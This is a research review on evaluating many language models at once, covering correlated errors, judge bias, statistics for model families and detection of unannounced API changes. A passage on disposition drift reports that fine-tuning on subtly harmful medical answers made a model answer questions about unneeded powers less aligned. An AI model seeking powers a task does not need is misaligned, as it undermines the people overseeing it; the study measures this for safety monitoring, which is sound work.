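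Kim and colleagues used regression to study what makes two models agree on errors. In the HELM data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average accuracy than when both were average. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture 7.6, and the same difference in accuracy about 5.0. In a third data set, where 20 models rated how well job applicants fitted a post, the effect of a shared developer was not significant. The regressions explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in agreement between pairs, so other factors account for much of it.

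In a simulation based on the job ratings, 20 firms each picked a language model at random, ranked the applicants with it and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Five or six independent rankings would leave about as many applicants without an interview as the 20 firms did. Some of the agreement may be legitimate, since competent screeners should favour the same strong applicants.

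### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

- c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages the sums over all questions.
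- c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models. It equals p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × *r*, where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The factor *r* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1).

If an API doesn't report probabilities, the tester can assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would then agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is 0.46. For two models with 50% accuracy, chance agreement is 33.3%, so the same 90% agreement gives a CAPA of 0.85.

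Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors were. A shared developer can't explain this trend, and it agrees with the strong effect of accuracy in Kim's regressions.

The trend doesn't prove that the developers copied each other. CAPA treats two models as independent if their errors fall on random questions, but some questions are hard for all models, and this raises the score above zero even for unrelated models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main cause. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

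Similarity also affects studies that use a language model as a judge. When Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers, it accepted 71% of those from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Choosing a judge from an outside developer therefore may not remove the bias.

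### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

Questions with fixed options are only a small part of what people ask language models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time." They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, each of which answered 100 prompts 50 times.

Jiang and colleagues compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as the maximum. Answers to the same prompt from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which nearly always answered different prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues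 suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes of the similarity between models but did not test either.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the random pairs are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format. Using the original answers from 43 of the models, they measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers convergent.

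In Jiang's data, 61.2% exceeded 0.8, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that an excess of roughly two to three times remains. But the 61.2% comes from a test of how much single models repeat themselves, so it is weak evidence about agreement between models. For different models, it is better to compare Jiang's averages of 0.71 to 0.82 with the new baseline of about 0.7, which leaves a gap of at most about 0.1. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

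Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. The 50 answers would all come from one model if every model wrote in its own distinct way, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 human writers.

The content of the answers provides stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, and a river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this could faithfully reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

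### Predicting shared errors from open-ended answers

If models that write similarly also had similar weaknesses, a tester could find related models without access to their training records. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested for this link in 38 model configurations, 29 of them accessed through OpenRouter. Each configuration answered each of Jiang's 100 open-ended prompts 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 190,000 answers. After removing 75 answers that contained more than 20 Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, they compared all 703 pairs of configurations.

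They measured how different two texts are with a file compressor, which stores repeated patterns in less space. The normalised compression distance between texts *x* and *y* is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

where *C* is the compressed size and *xy* is the two texts joined together. Suppose *x* compresses to 400 bytes and *y* to 500. If the joined text takes 800 bytes, the distance is (800 − 400)/500, or 0.8. If the texts share more patterns and the joined version takes only 600 bytes, it is 0.4.

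Two texts can also seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times and computed the distances again. Shuffling keeps the characters' frequencies but destroys their order. For each prompt, they then used regression to predict the real distances from the shuffled ones. Their measure of diversity is the part of the real distances that the regression did not predict, averaged over all prompts. It is positive when two models' texts are farther apart than their character frequencies alone would suggest.

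Tieman and Markou interpret the measure as a difference between the processes that generate the text, though they acknowledge it doesn't reconstruct a model's computation. The measure may partly reflect style. In their example of a positive score, GPT-5.6 and Grok gave answers that had similar meanings but differed in how much they elaborated.

The errors came from ten benchmarks, including school maths, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou took all combinations of answers in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer.

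They then corrected this share for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 25% of the combinations with at least one error. If two wrong answers coincide half the time, the expected share of identical errors is 12.5%. An observed share of 25% then gives a corrected score of (0.25 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), or 0.14. Unlike a baseline that assumes random choice, this one allows for tempting wrong options, but it still ignores that some questions are hard for every model.

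Pairs of models with more diverse writing shared fewer errors. The rank correlation between writing diversity and shared errors averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, which was measured with embeddings as in Jiang's study. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.452. With a control for accuracy alone, the average was −0.148, and difference in meaning had almost no correlation with shared errors (−0.019).

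The prediction is weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. The interval also reflects only variation between benchmarks, which all used the same 38 configurations. When Tieman and Markou resampled the configurations, the intervals excluded zero on four of the ten benchmarks.

The result also depends on the analysis. Before the correction for character frequencies, pairs with a greater compression distance shared slightly more errors (correlation +0.101). The correlation also varied with how accuracy was controlled. In a check that did not control for meaning, it was −0.143 with accuracy ranks, −0.110 with a quadratic curve and only −0.026 with a straight line. Tieman and Markou justify using ranks by the shape of the data, but researchers should confirm the result on another fleet before anyone uses the measure to choose independent models.

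Even the pairs with the most different writing shared more errors than the baseline predicts. Their average corrected score was 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing.

The 703 pairs are not independent, because each of the 38 configurations appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou split each pair's value into a contribution from each model and a remainder specific to the pair. The variance of the average over all pairs is

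Var = 4σ_a²/M + σ_e² / (M(M − 1)/2)

where *M* is the number of models, σ_a² the variance of the models' contributions and σ_e² the variance of the remainder. The models' contributions account for 58.6% of the variance in the compression measure's ranks. With that share, the formula implies that 703 pairs give an average about as precise as 32 independent pairs would.

### Analysing a fleet with only eight families

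The design effect describes how much precision a fleet loses, but the tester still needs a valid confidence interval. The table compares four methods on an invented fleet of 40 models in eight equal families. The models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, *ρ* is 0.5, and the families are independent draws from a normal distribution.

| Method | Typical interval around the fleet average | How often it contains the true average |
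|---|---|---|
| Treat the 40 models as independent | ±3.1 points | about 75% |
| Resample whole families | ±5.0 points | about 89% |
| Average each family, then use the eight averages | ±6.5 points | 95% |
| Pick one random model per family | ±8.4 points | 95% |

The third method is simple and still works with eight families. The tester treats the family averages as eight observations and uses 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96, because eight observations give only a rough estimate of the spread. The drawbacks are a wider interval and equal weight for every developer, however many models it sells.

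Picking one model per family is also valid with eight families, and it saves money if the tester decides on it before collecting data. If the tester already has answers from all 40 models, this method discards 32 models' answers, and the result depends on which models the tester draws. Repeating the draw many times, as Parikh did in the census, shows how much the result varies.

Resampling whole families (the cluster bootstrap) means drawing eight families at random with replacement, recalculating the result and repeating this thousands of times. It suits statistics that have no simple formula. But with eight families, a typical draw contains only about five different families, and the intervals are too narrow. Qiu found the same problem with ten templates of maths questions. Tieman and Markou resampled individual models instead, which treats related models as independent and is safe only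 if the fleet has few of them. Their fleet includes two configurations of GPT-5.6 Terra.

A statistical model with family random effects estimates *F* and *M* together. It handles families of unequal size and can include prompts, dates and model sizes. With eight families, its intervals need the same small-sample correction as those from family averages, because an interval based on 1.96 standard errors contains the true value only about 91% of the time. The estimated variance between families can be zero by chance, and the software then treats the 40 models as independent. A Bayesian version can avoid this by assuming a plausible range for the variance in advance, but with so few families that assumption noticeably affects the answer.

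With eight families, leaving out one at a time can test whether a single developer produces the whole result, as Anthropic largely did in Affonso's games. Parikh ran a similar check on the census by removing each model's own family from the reference pool, and the ranking hardly changed. Passing such a test doesn't make an interval valid, and the test can't detect an influence that all eight developers share.

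Some claims, such as that newer models agree with users more than older ones, can be tested using only comparisons within families. Subtracting one model's score from another's in the same family cancels whatever the two have in common. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.008 if agreement rises in all eight families, and 0.07 if it rises in seven and falls in one.

Biologists use the same idea to compare related species. The method of independent contrasts, which Joseph Felsenstein introduced in 1985, replaces the species' values with differences between neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree. The 40 models would give 32 contrasts within families and seven between them. A study of model size could use all 39, but a study of the developer's home country could use only the seven between families, because country doesn't vary within a family. Phylogenetic regression instead converts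 the tree into an expected correlation for every pair of species.

Both methods require a known tree, and developers often don't disclose which model they built from which. Distillation also passes traits from one branch to another, which a tree can't represent. Anthropologists face a similar difficulty, called Galton's problem, because societies borrow customs from their neighbours as well as inheriting them. One of their solutions is to study a single society from each group of related cultures, which is like picking one model per family.

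Another is a regression in which each society's value may depend on those of its relatives and neighbours. For language models, measured similarity could replace geographic distance, although the compression measure is still too weak a predictor to rely on. Eight families are too few to estimate how strong the dependence is, so the tester can assume several values and report the effect of each. With ρ_w at 0.5, the 40 models are equivalent to about 13 independent ones if ρ_b is 0, about eight if it is 0.05 and about six if it is 0.1.

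## Watching 189 endpoints for unannounced changes

The calculations so far assume that each model stays the same while the tester collects its answers. That assumption fails if the provider makes a silent update, which means changing a served model in a way that affects its behaviour without publicly disclosing it. If this happens halfway through a study, the tester averages the answers of two different models under one name.

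### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely reported study of changing models, compared versions that openly differed. It used the same prompts on the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

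This fall occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed on 70% of the problems and the March version still on 52%. That improvement is uncertain with only 50 problems. Treating the two sets of answers as unpaired gives it a 95% interval of about −1 to 37 points.

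A second result depended on the choice of test items. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the March and June versions. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers Chart Alarming Decline in ChatGPT Response Quality* presented this as a loss of quality. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". That change in the usual answer is enough to take accuracy from close to 100% to close to zero on a test made up only of primes.

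Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy on it fell from 84% to 51% in the June version. That version classified about 99% of the numbers as composite, so its score was close to the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. The 84% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who judged both versions equally bad. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of composites are even.

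Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. Zou similarly said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The study did establish that the versions differed by much more than chance. On 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and the two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Without these reruns, we couldn't tell how much of the 27% was ordinary variation between repeats. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some mistakes and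 made new ones.

Zou told Fortune (2023) that the study's main message was that models drift, and that it is extremely important to keep monitoring them. Comparing two announced versions cannot show how often providers change an endpoint without saying so, and running benchmarks around the clock is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day on a version of *HELM Lite*, but stopped after 40 days because it cost five dollars a day.

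### Log probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made monitoring much cheaper by requesting a single token and looking at the probabilities the model used to pick it. To produce a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.25 becomes −1.39. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the token the model picked.

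Log probabilities for the same prompt fluctuate between requests even when the model hasn't changed, although they are calculated before any random choice. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter how the calculations are carried out and rounded. Successive requests may also go to different processors. A tester therefore can't conclude from a difference between two requests that the model has changed, and has to compare averages from two periods.

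The test statistic is the average gap between the two periods:

S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|

Here ā_i is the average log probability of token *i* in one period and *n* is the number of tokens. If a token is missing from one reply's list, Chauvin and colleagues give it the lowest value on that list. In this invented example, the tester sends a prompt four times in each period and follows two tokens:

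| First token | Four requests before | Average | Four requests after | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.70, −0.72, −0.69, −0.73 | −0.71 | −0.80, −0.78, −0.82, −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.09 |
| "It" | −1.40, −1.36, −1.42, −1.38 | −1.39 | −1.25, −1.27, −1.22, −1.26 | −1.25 | 0.14 |

*S* is the average of 0.09 and 0.14, or 0.115. A permutation test shows whether fluctuation alone could produce a value that large. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the tester pools the eight replies, divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways and recalculates *S* each time. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 0.115, which gives a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. With larger samples, the tester uses a random selection of divisions.

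Eight requests are enough here because each one returns the probabilities themselves. The probability of "Hello" fell from 49% to 45%. A tester who saw only the chosen words would need about 2,200 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### TinyChange

To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of deliberately altered models. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. They trained some variants for 1 to 512 extra steps, with one example per step. In others, they deleted a fraction of the weights or added random noise to them.

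They compared log-probability tracking with two other methods. One uses 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares samples of longer answers.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

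The AUC is the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so average accuracy alone is a weak reason to prefer log probabilities. Their clearer advantages are that they cost less and detect smaller changes. Log probabilities reliably revealed the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half.

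The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume the tester sends each prompt once an hour. Each test uses ten replies per prompt from each period, so collecting enough data after a change takes ten hours.

All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary training step.

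### 37 suspected changes

Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They followed individual endpoints for different lengths of time, which add up to 42.8 endpoint-years. (An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for one year.)

Hourly checks over that time amount to about 375,000 comparisons, so the usual 5% threshold would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They compared each block of 24 replies with the block before it, and flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

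An *S* of 1.0 is a large shift, meaning that the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the invented example, with an *S* of 0.115, would not have counted, and neither would many of the small changes the method can detect in TinyChange.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
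| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

Open-weight models account for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, but also for most of the time watched. If all the endpoints at xAI, OpenAI and Azure served closed models, there were about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint-year for open-weight models and 0.3 for closed ones. So published weights did not make an endpoint more stable, and the host can still change how it runs them. One of the three suspected changes to closed models affected OpenAI's GPT-4o at Azure, although OpenAI's own endpoints showed none.

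Nobody outside the providers knows which of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. Two of the 37 are probably duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Another, at Chutes, altered the returned tokens but not their probabilities, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

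The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a test request. The ten monitored providers did not include Anthropic or Google, which together developed 26 of the 105 models in Parikh's census. Endpoints can also stop supporting the method. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token request there.

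### Expected changes during a three-month study

Parikh's census tested 41 models in both July and the autumn. A study that follows 41 endpoints for three months covers 10.25 endpoint-years (41 × 0.25). At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, the tester should expect 8.8 changes. At the combined rate for xAI and OpenAI, one change in 9.7 endpoint-years, the tester should expect 1.1.

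Neither figure is a safe estimate for another fleet. Half of the observation time behind the overall rate came from Chutes and Nebius, which both host open-weight models. A fleet of models that come directly from their developers may be much more stable. The lower rate comes from two such developers, but it is based on a single event. If changes occur independently, one event in 9.7 endpoint-years is compatible with anything from almost no changes to about six in the three-month study.

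Both rates also count only large shifts and leave out endpoints that don't return log probabilities. At least one of the OpenAI endpoints was a dated snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and a fleet of aliases could change more often. We can't tell from the small divergence between the census's pooled July and autumn answers (0.031 bits) which rate is closer for its own fleet.

Shortening the data collection reduces the expected number of changes, whatever the true rate is. If the tester collects all the answers from the 41 endpoints in one day, the expected number falls to about 0.1 even at the overall rate.

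### Monitoring without log probabilities

For endpoints that return only text, one option is to compare the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and scored each text on features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. They compared the distributions of each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. The test could tell different models apart, such as successive OpenAI models, but telling a model from a slightly altered copy is harder.

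In a fleet study, testers can run the same test on answers they already have, for example to compare answer lengths in the first and last weeks. The test assumes independent texts, so repeats of the same prompt need the same care as in any other comparison. Testers who compare many features also have to correct for the number of tests, as Dima and colleagues did.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes to a model from single tokens of text. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Suppose two tokens both score 5.00, and a small change to the model raises one of them to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of choosing that token rises from 50% to just 50.25%. The model divides scores by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.001 the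 gap between the scores becomes 10 and the probability rises to 99.995%. A model that used to give each of two answers about half the time now gives the same one almost every time.

To look for border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeps those that draw more than one answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then collected 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs and compared three new answers per input with these at each later check. On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

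They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them is listed in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. The changelog entry confirms the detection, but it also means the update was not silent. A tester who hadn't read the changelog would still have recorded the new model's answers under the old name.

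Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate found using log probabilities. The two studies used different endpoints, dates and thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't mean providers had started making changes more often. At 2.4 per endpoint-year, the expected number of changes in the three-month study of 41 endpoints would be about 25.

The method depends on a very low temperature, but only 58 of the 105 routes in Parikh's census clearly responded to a request for temperature 0. It also requires access to the first token the model produces, and it failed on two Amazon endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning.

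### Whether the behaviour under study changed

An alarm from any of these methods may mean only that the provider has installed new processors. Chauvin and colleagues count this as a change because any systematic difference can affect reproducibility, but researchers studying flattery need to know whether the model now flatters more. They can't rule that out just because there was no alarm. A new filter that blocks medical questions, for example, wouldn't change the reply to "x".

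*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures changes in behaviour directly. Kaplan uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or declining powers that a task doesn't require. One set of probes consists of 30 questions about such powers, each in six wordings. Another language model classifies the answers as aligned or not, and Kaplan measures the change in the share of aligned answers. Kaplan also checks the calibration of this measurement.

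In the null test, each model answered every probe twice under the same conditions, so any difference between the two samples had to be noise. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of 40 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance.

Positive controls show that the instrument responds to a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied how many of the answers were subtly harmful. When all the training answers were harmful, Qwen's answers about its own powers were aligned 12 percentage points less often than after training on correct answers (95% interval 8 to 17).

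An equivalence bound limits how large an undetected change could be, which a non-significant result alone does not do. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's measured change was −1.2 points, with an equivalence bound of 3 points either way.

That bound holds only for Kaplan's test in which Qwen reasoned before answering. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points below the model trained on correct answers. A study of many models that leaves each one at its default reasoning setting could miss this kind of change.

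With 80% power, the 30 questions could detect changes as small as about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. For Qwen without reasoning, and for Llama, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points because those answers varied more. Readings of the unmodified Qwen also differed by up to 3 points between server instances. Kaplan could avoid this by running both versions on the same server, but a customer of a commercial API can't.

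Kaplan compared the bounds with a 5-point margin but had not set it as a test criterion before seeing the data. The study also didn't test closed models or real provider updates, so its detection limits may not hold for them. A tester can still apply the same checks to any model that answers questions.

### Sentinel prompts, interleaving and baseline runs

The order of the requests determines how a change affects the results. If a tester finishes one model before starting the next, a gateway change between the two runs looks like a difference between the models. If the tester sends half the prompts in the first week and half in the second, an update between the two batches looks like a difference between the prompts.

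Interleaving prevents both problems. The tester divides the work into rounds and sends every prompt once to every model in each round, in random order, so eight repeats take eight rounds. A change at the gateway falls in the same round for every model it affects. An update to a single model appears as a break between that model's earlier and later rounds, which the tester can analyse separately.

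Sentinel prompts help to date such a break. The tester sends this small, fixed set of prompts to every endpoint throughout the study, only to detect changes. For endpoints that return log probabilities, the letter "x" is enough as a prompt. Where a temperature of 0 works, the tester can use border inputs. For the remaining endpoints, the tester can use a few prompts about the behaviour under study, but these are much less sensitive to changes.

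Suppose the tester sends 20 such prompts eight times each at the start of the study and again at the end. With the variances from the earlier example of two models that agree with mistaken claims, the agreement rate must shift by 14 points for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Correcting for tests on 41 models raises this threshold to 20 points. Sending all 816 prompts once at each date would let the tester detect a 5-point shift in a single model.

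Sentinels of this kind therefore can't show that the behaviour stayed the same. With a standard error of 5 points, the 90% interval extends about 8 points to either side, so it can't fit within a margin of 5 points. With the full set of prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval extends 2.9 points to either side. If the measured difference is smaller than about 2 points, the tester can conclude that any change in the average was less than 5 points.

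The tester runs the full set of prompts twice in quick succession at the start and once more at the end, then compares the results. The first two runs are a null test, because they show how much the results vary when the model has probably not changed. An older snapshot of one of the models can serve as a positive control if its behaviour is known to differ.

It also helps to include an open-weight model that the tester runs on their own machine with fixed weights and software. If its scores change too, the cause probably lies in the tester's scripts or in the model that judges the answers. Kaplan included the unmodified model in every session for a similar reason.

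If a sentinel signals a change but the full rerun stays within the margin, the tester can keep the data together and report the date of the alarm. If the rerun shows that the behaviour has shifted, the answers from before and after that date belong to two different models and need separate entries in the results. If the rerun is too imprecise to decide, it is safest to use only the answers from before the alarm.

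## What a version name fixes, provider by provider

Monitoring can reveal that a model changed during a study, but a tester also needs to know before starting what the provider has promised to keep fixed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine developers and seven hosts tell the public about changes to the models they serve. They wanted to know whether an outsider can connect a published safety evaluation to the model customers reach through the API.

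### The Silent Updates scorecard

The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The hosts are three large cloud services (AWS Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Azure OpenAI) and four smaller companies (Fireworks AI, Groq, Replicate and Together AI). Abraham and Bucknall wrote 29 questions for the developers, covering version names, changelogs, differences between the API and the chatbot, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Most answers earn 0 or 1 point. A few numerical answers, such as the number of days' notice before retirement, earn up to 3, and the maximum total is 37. The hosts get four separate questions.

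One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a quoted passage for each score. Where documents had changed, the rater also used archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The results contain at least one slip, since the number of developers whose changelogs describe changes in behaviour is four in the text and three in the figures beside it.

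| What the rater looked for | Developers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a date or version | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can pin | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Changelog entries about safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot available through the API | 1 |
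| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

OpenAI has the highest total, 23 points, and Meta has the lowest, 8. The totals are a poor guide for testers because they combine points for very different things. For example, OpenAI gets no point for naming the snapshot it evaluated, and half of Meta's points come from its safety evaluations. Meta's API was also behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

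Seven of the developers also run a chatbot, and none discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. A tester who measures a model through the API therefore can't assume the results apply to the chatbot of the same name.

The zero for verification depends on a strict standard. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, so a customer who trusts Anthropic can match the API's model name to the report. Abraham and Bucknall still give no point, because outsiders can't check that the weights, hidden instructions and filters are the same. Some of the report's figures for dangerous capabilities are also the highest values across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Anthropic comes close to meeting the criterion if the provider's word is enough, but no developer does if the tester needs proof.

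### Eleven models behind one name

Customers of DeepSeek could send requests to `deepseek-chat` for about two years without changing their code. DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows which model answered them:

| From | Model behind `deepseek-chat` |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
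| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

Abraham and Bucknall count the first ten releases, which span nearly nineteen months. The gaps between releases range from 7 to 150 days. A 90-day study started on a random day between the first and last dates in the table would have had an 83% chance of spanning at least one change.

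Some of the changes were large. In DeepSeek's own tests, the March 2025 update raised the score on a maths competition from 39.6% to 59.4%. DeepSeek published each update with a date and a version, so none was silent. But the change log gives no separate names for the older versions, so testers had no documented way to go back to the previous model through DeepSeek. Other hosts can keep running the published weights, which is how Parikh could still compare V3-0324 with V3.2 in 2026.

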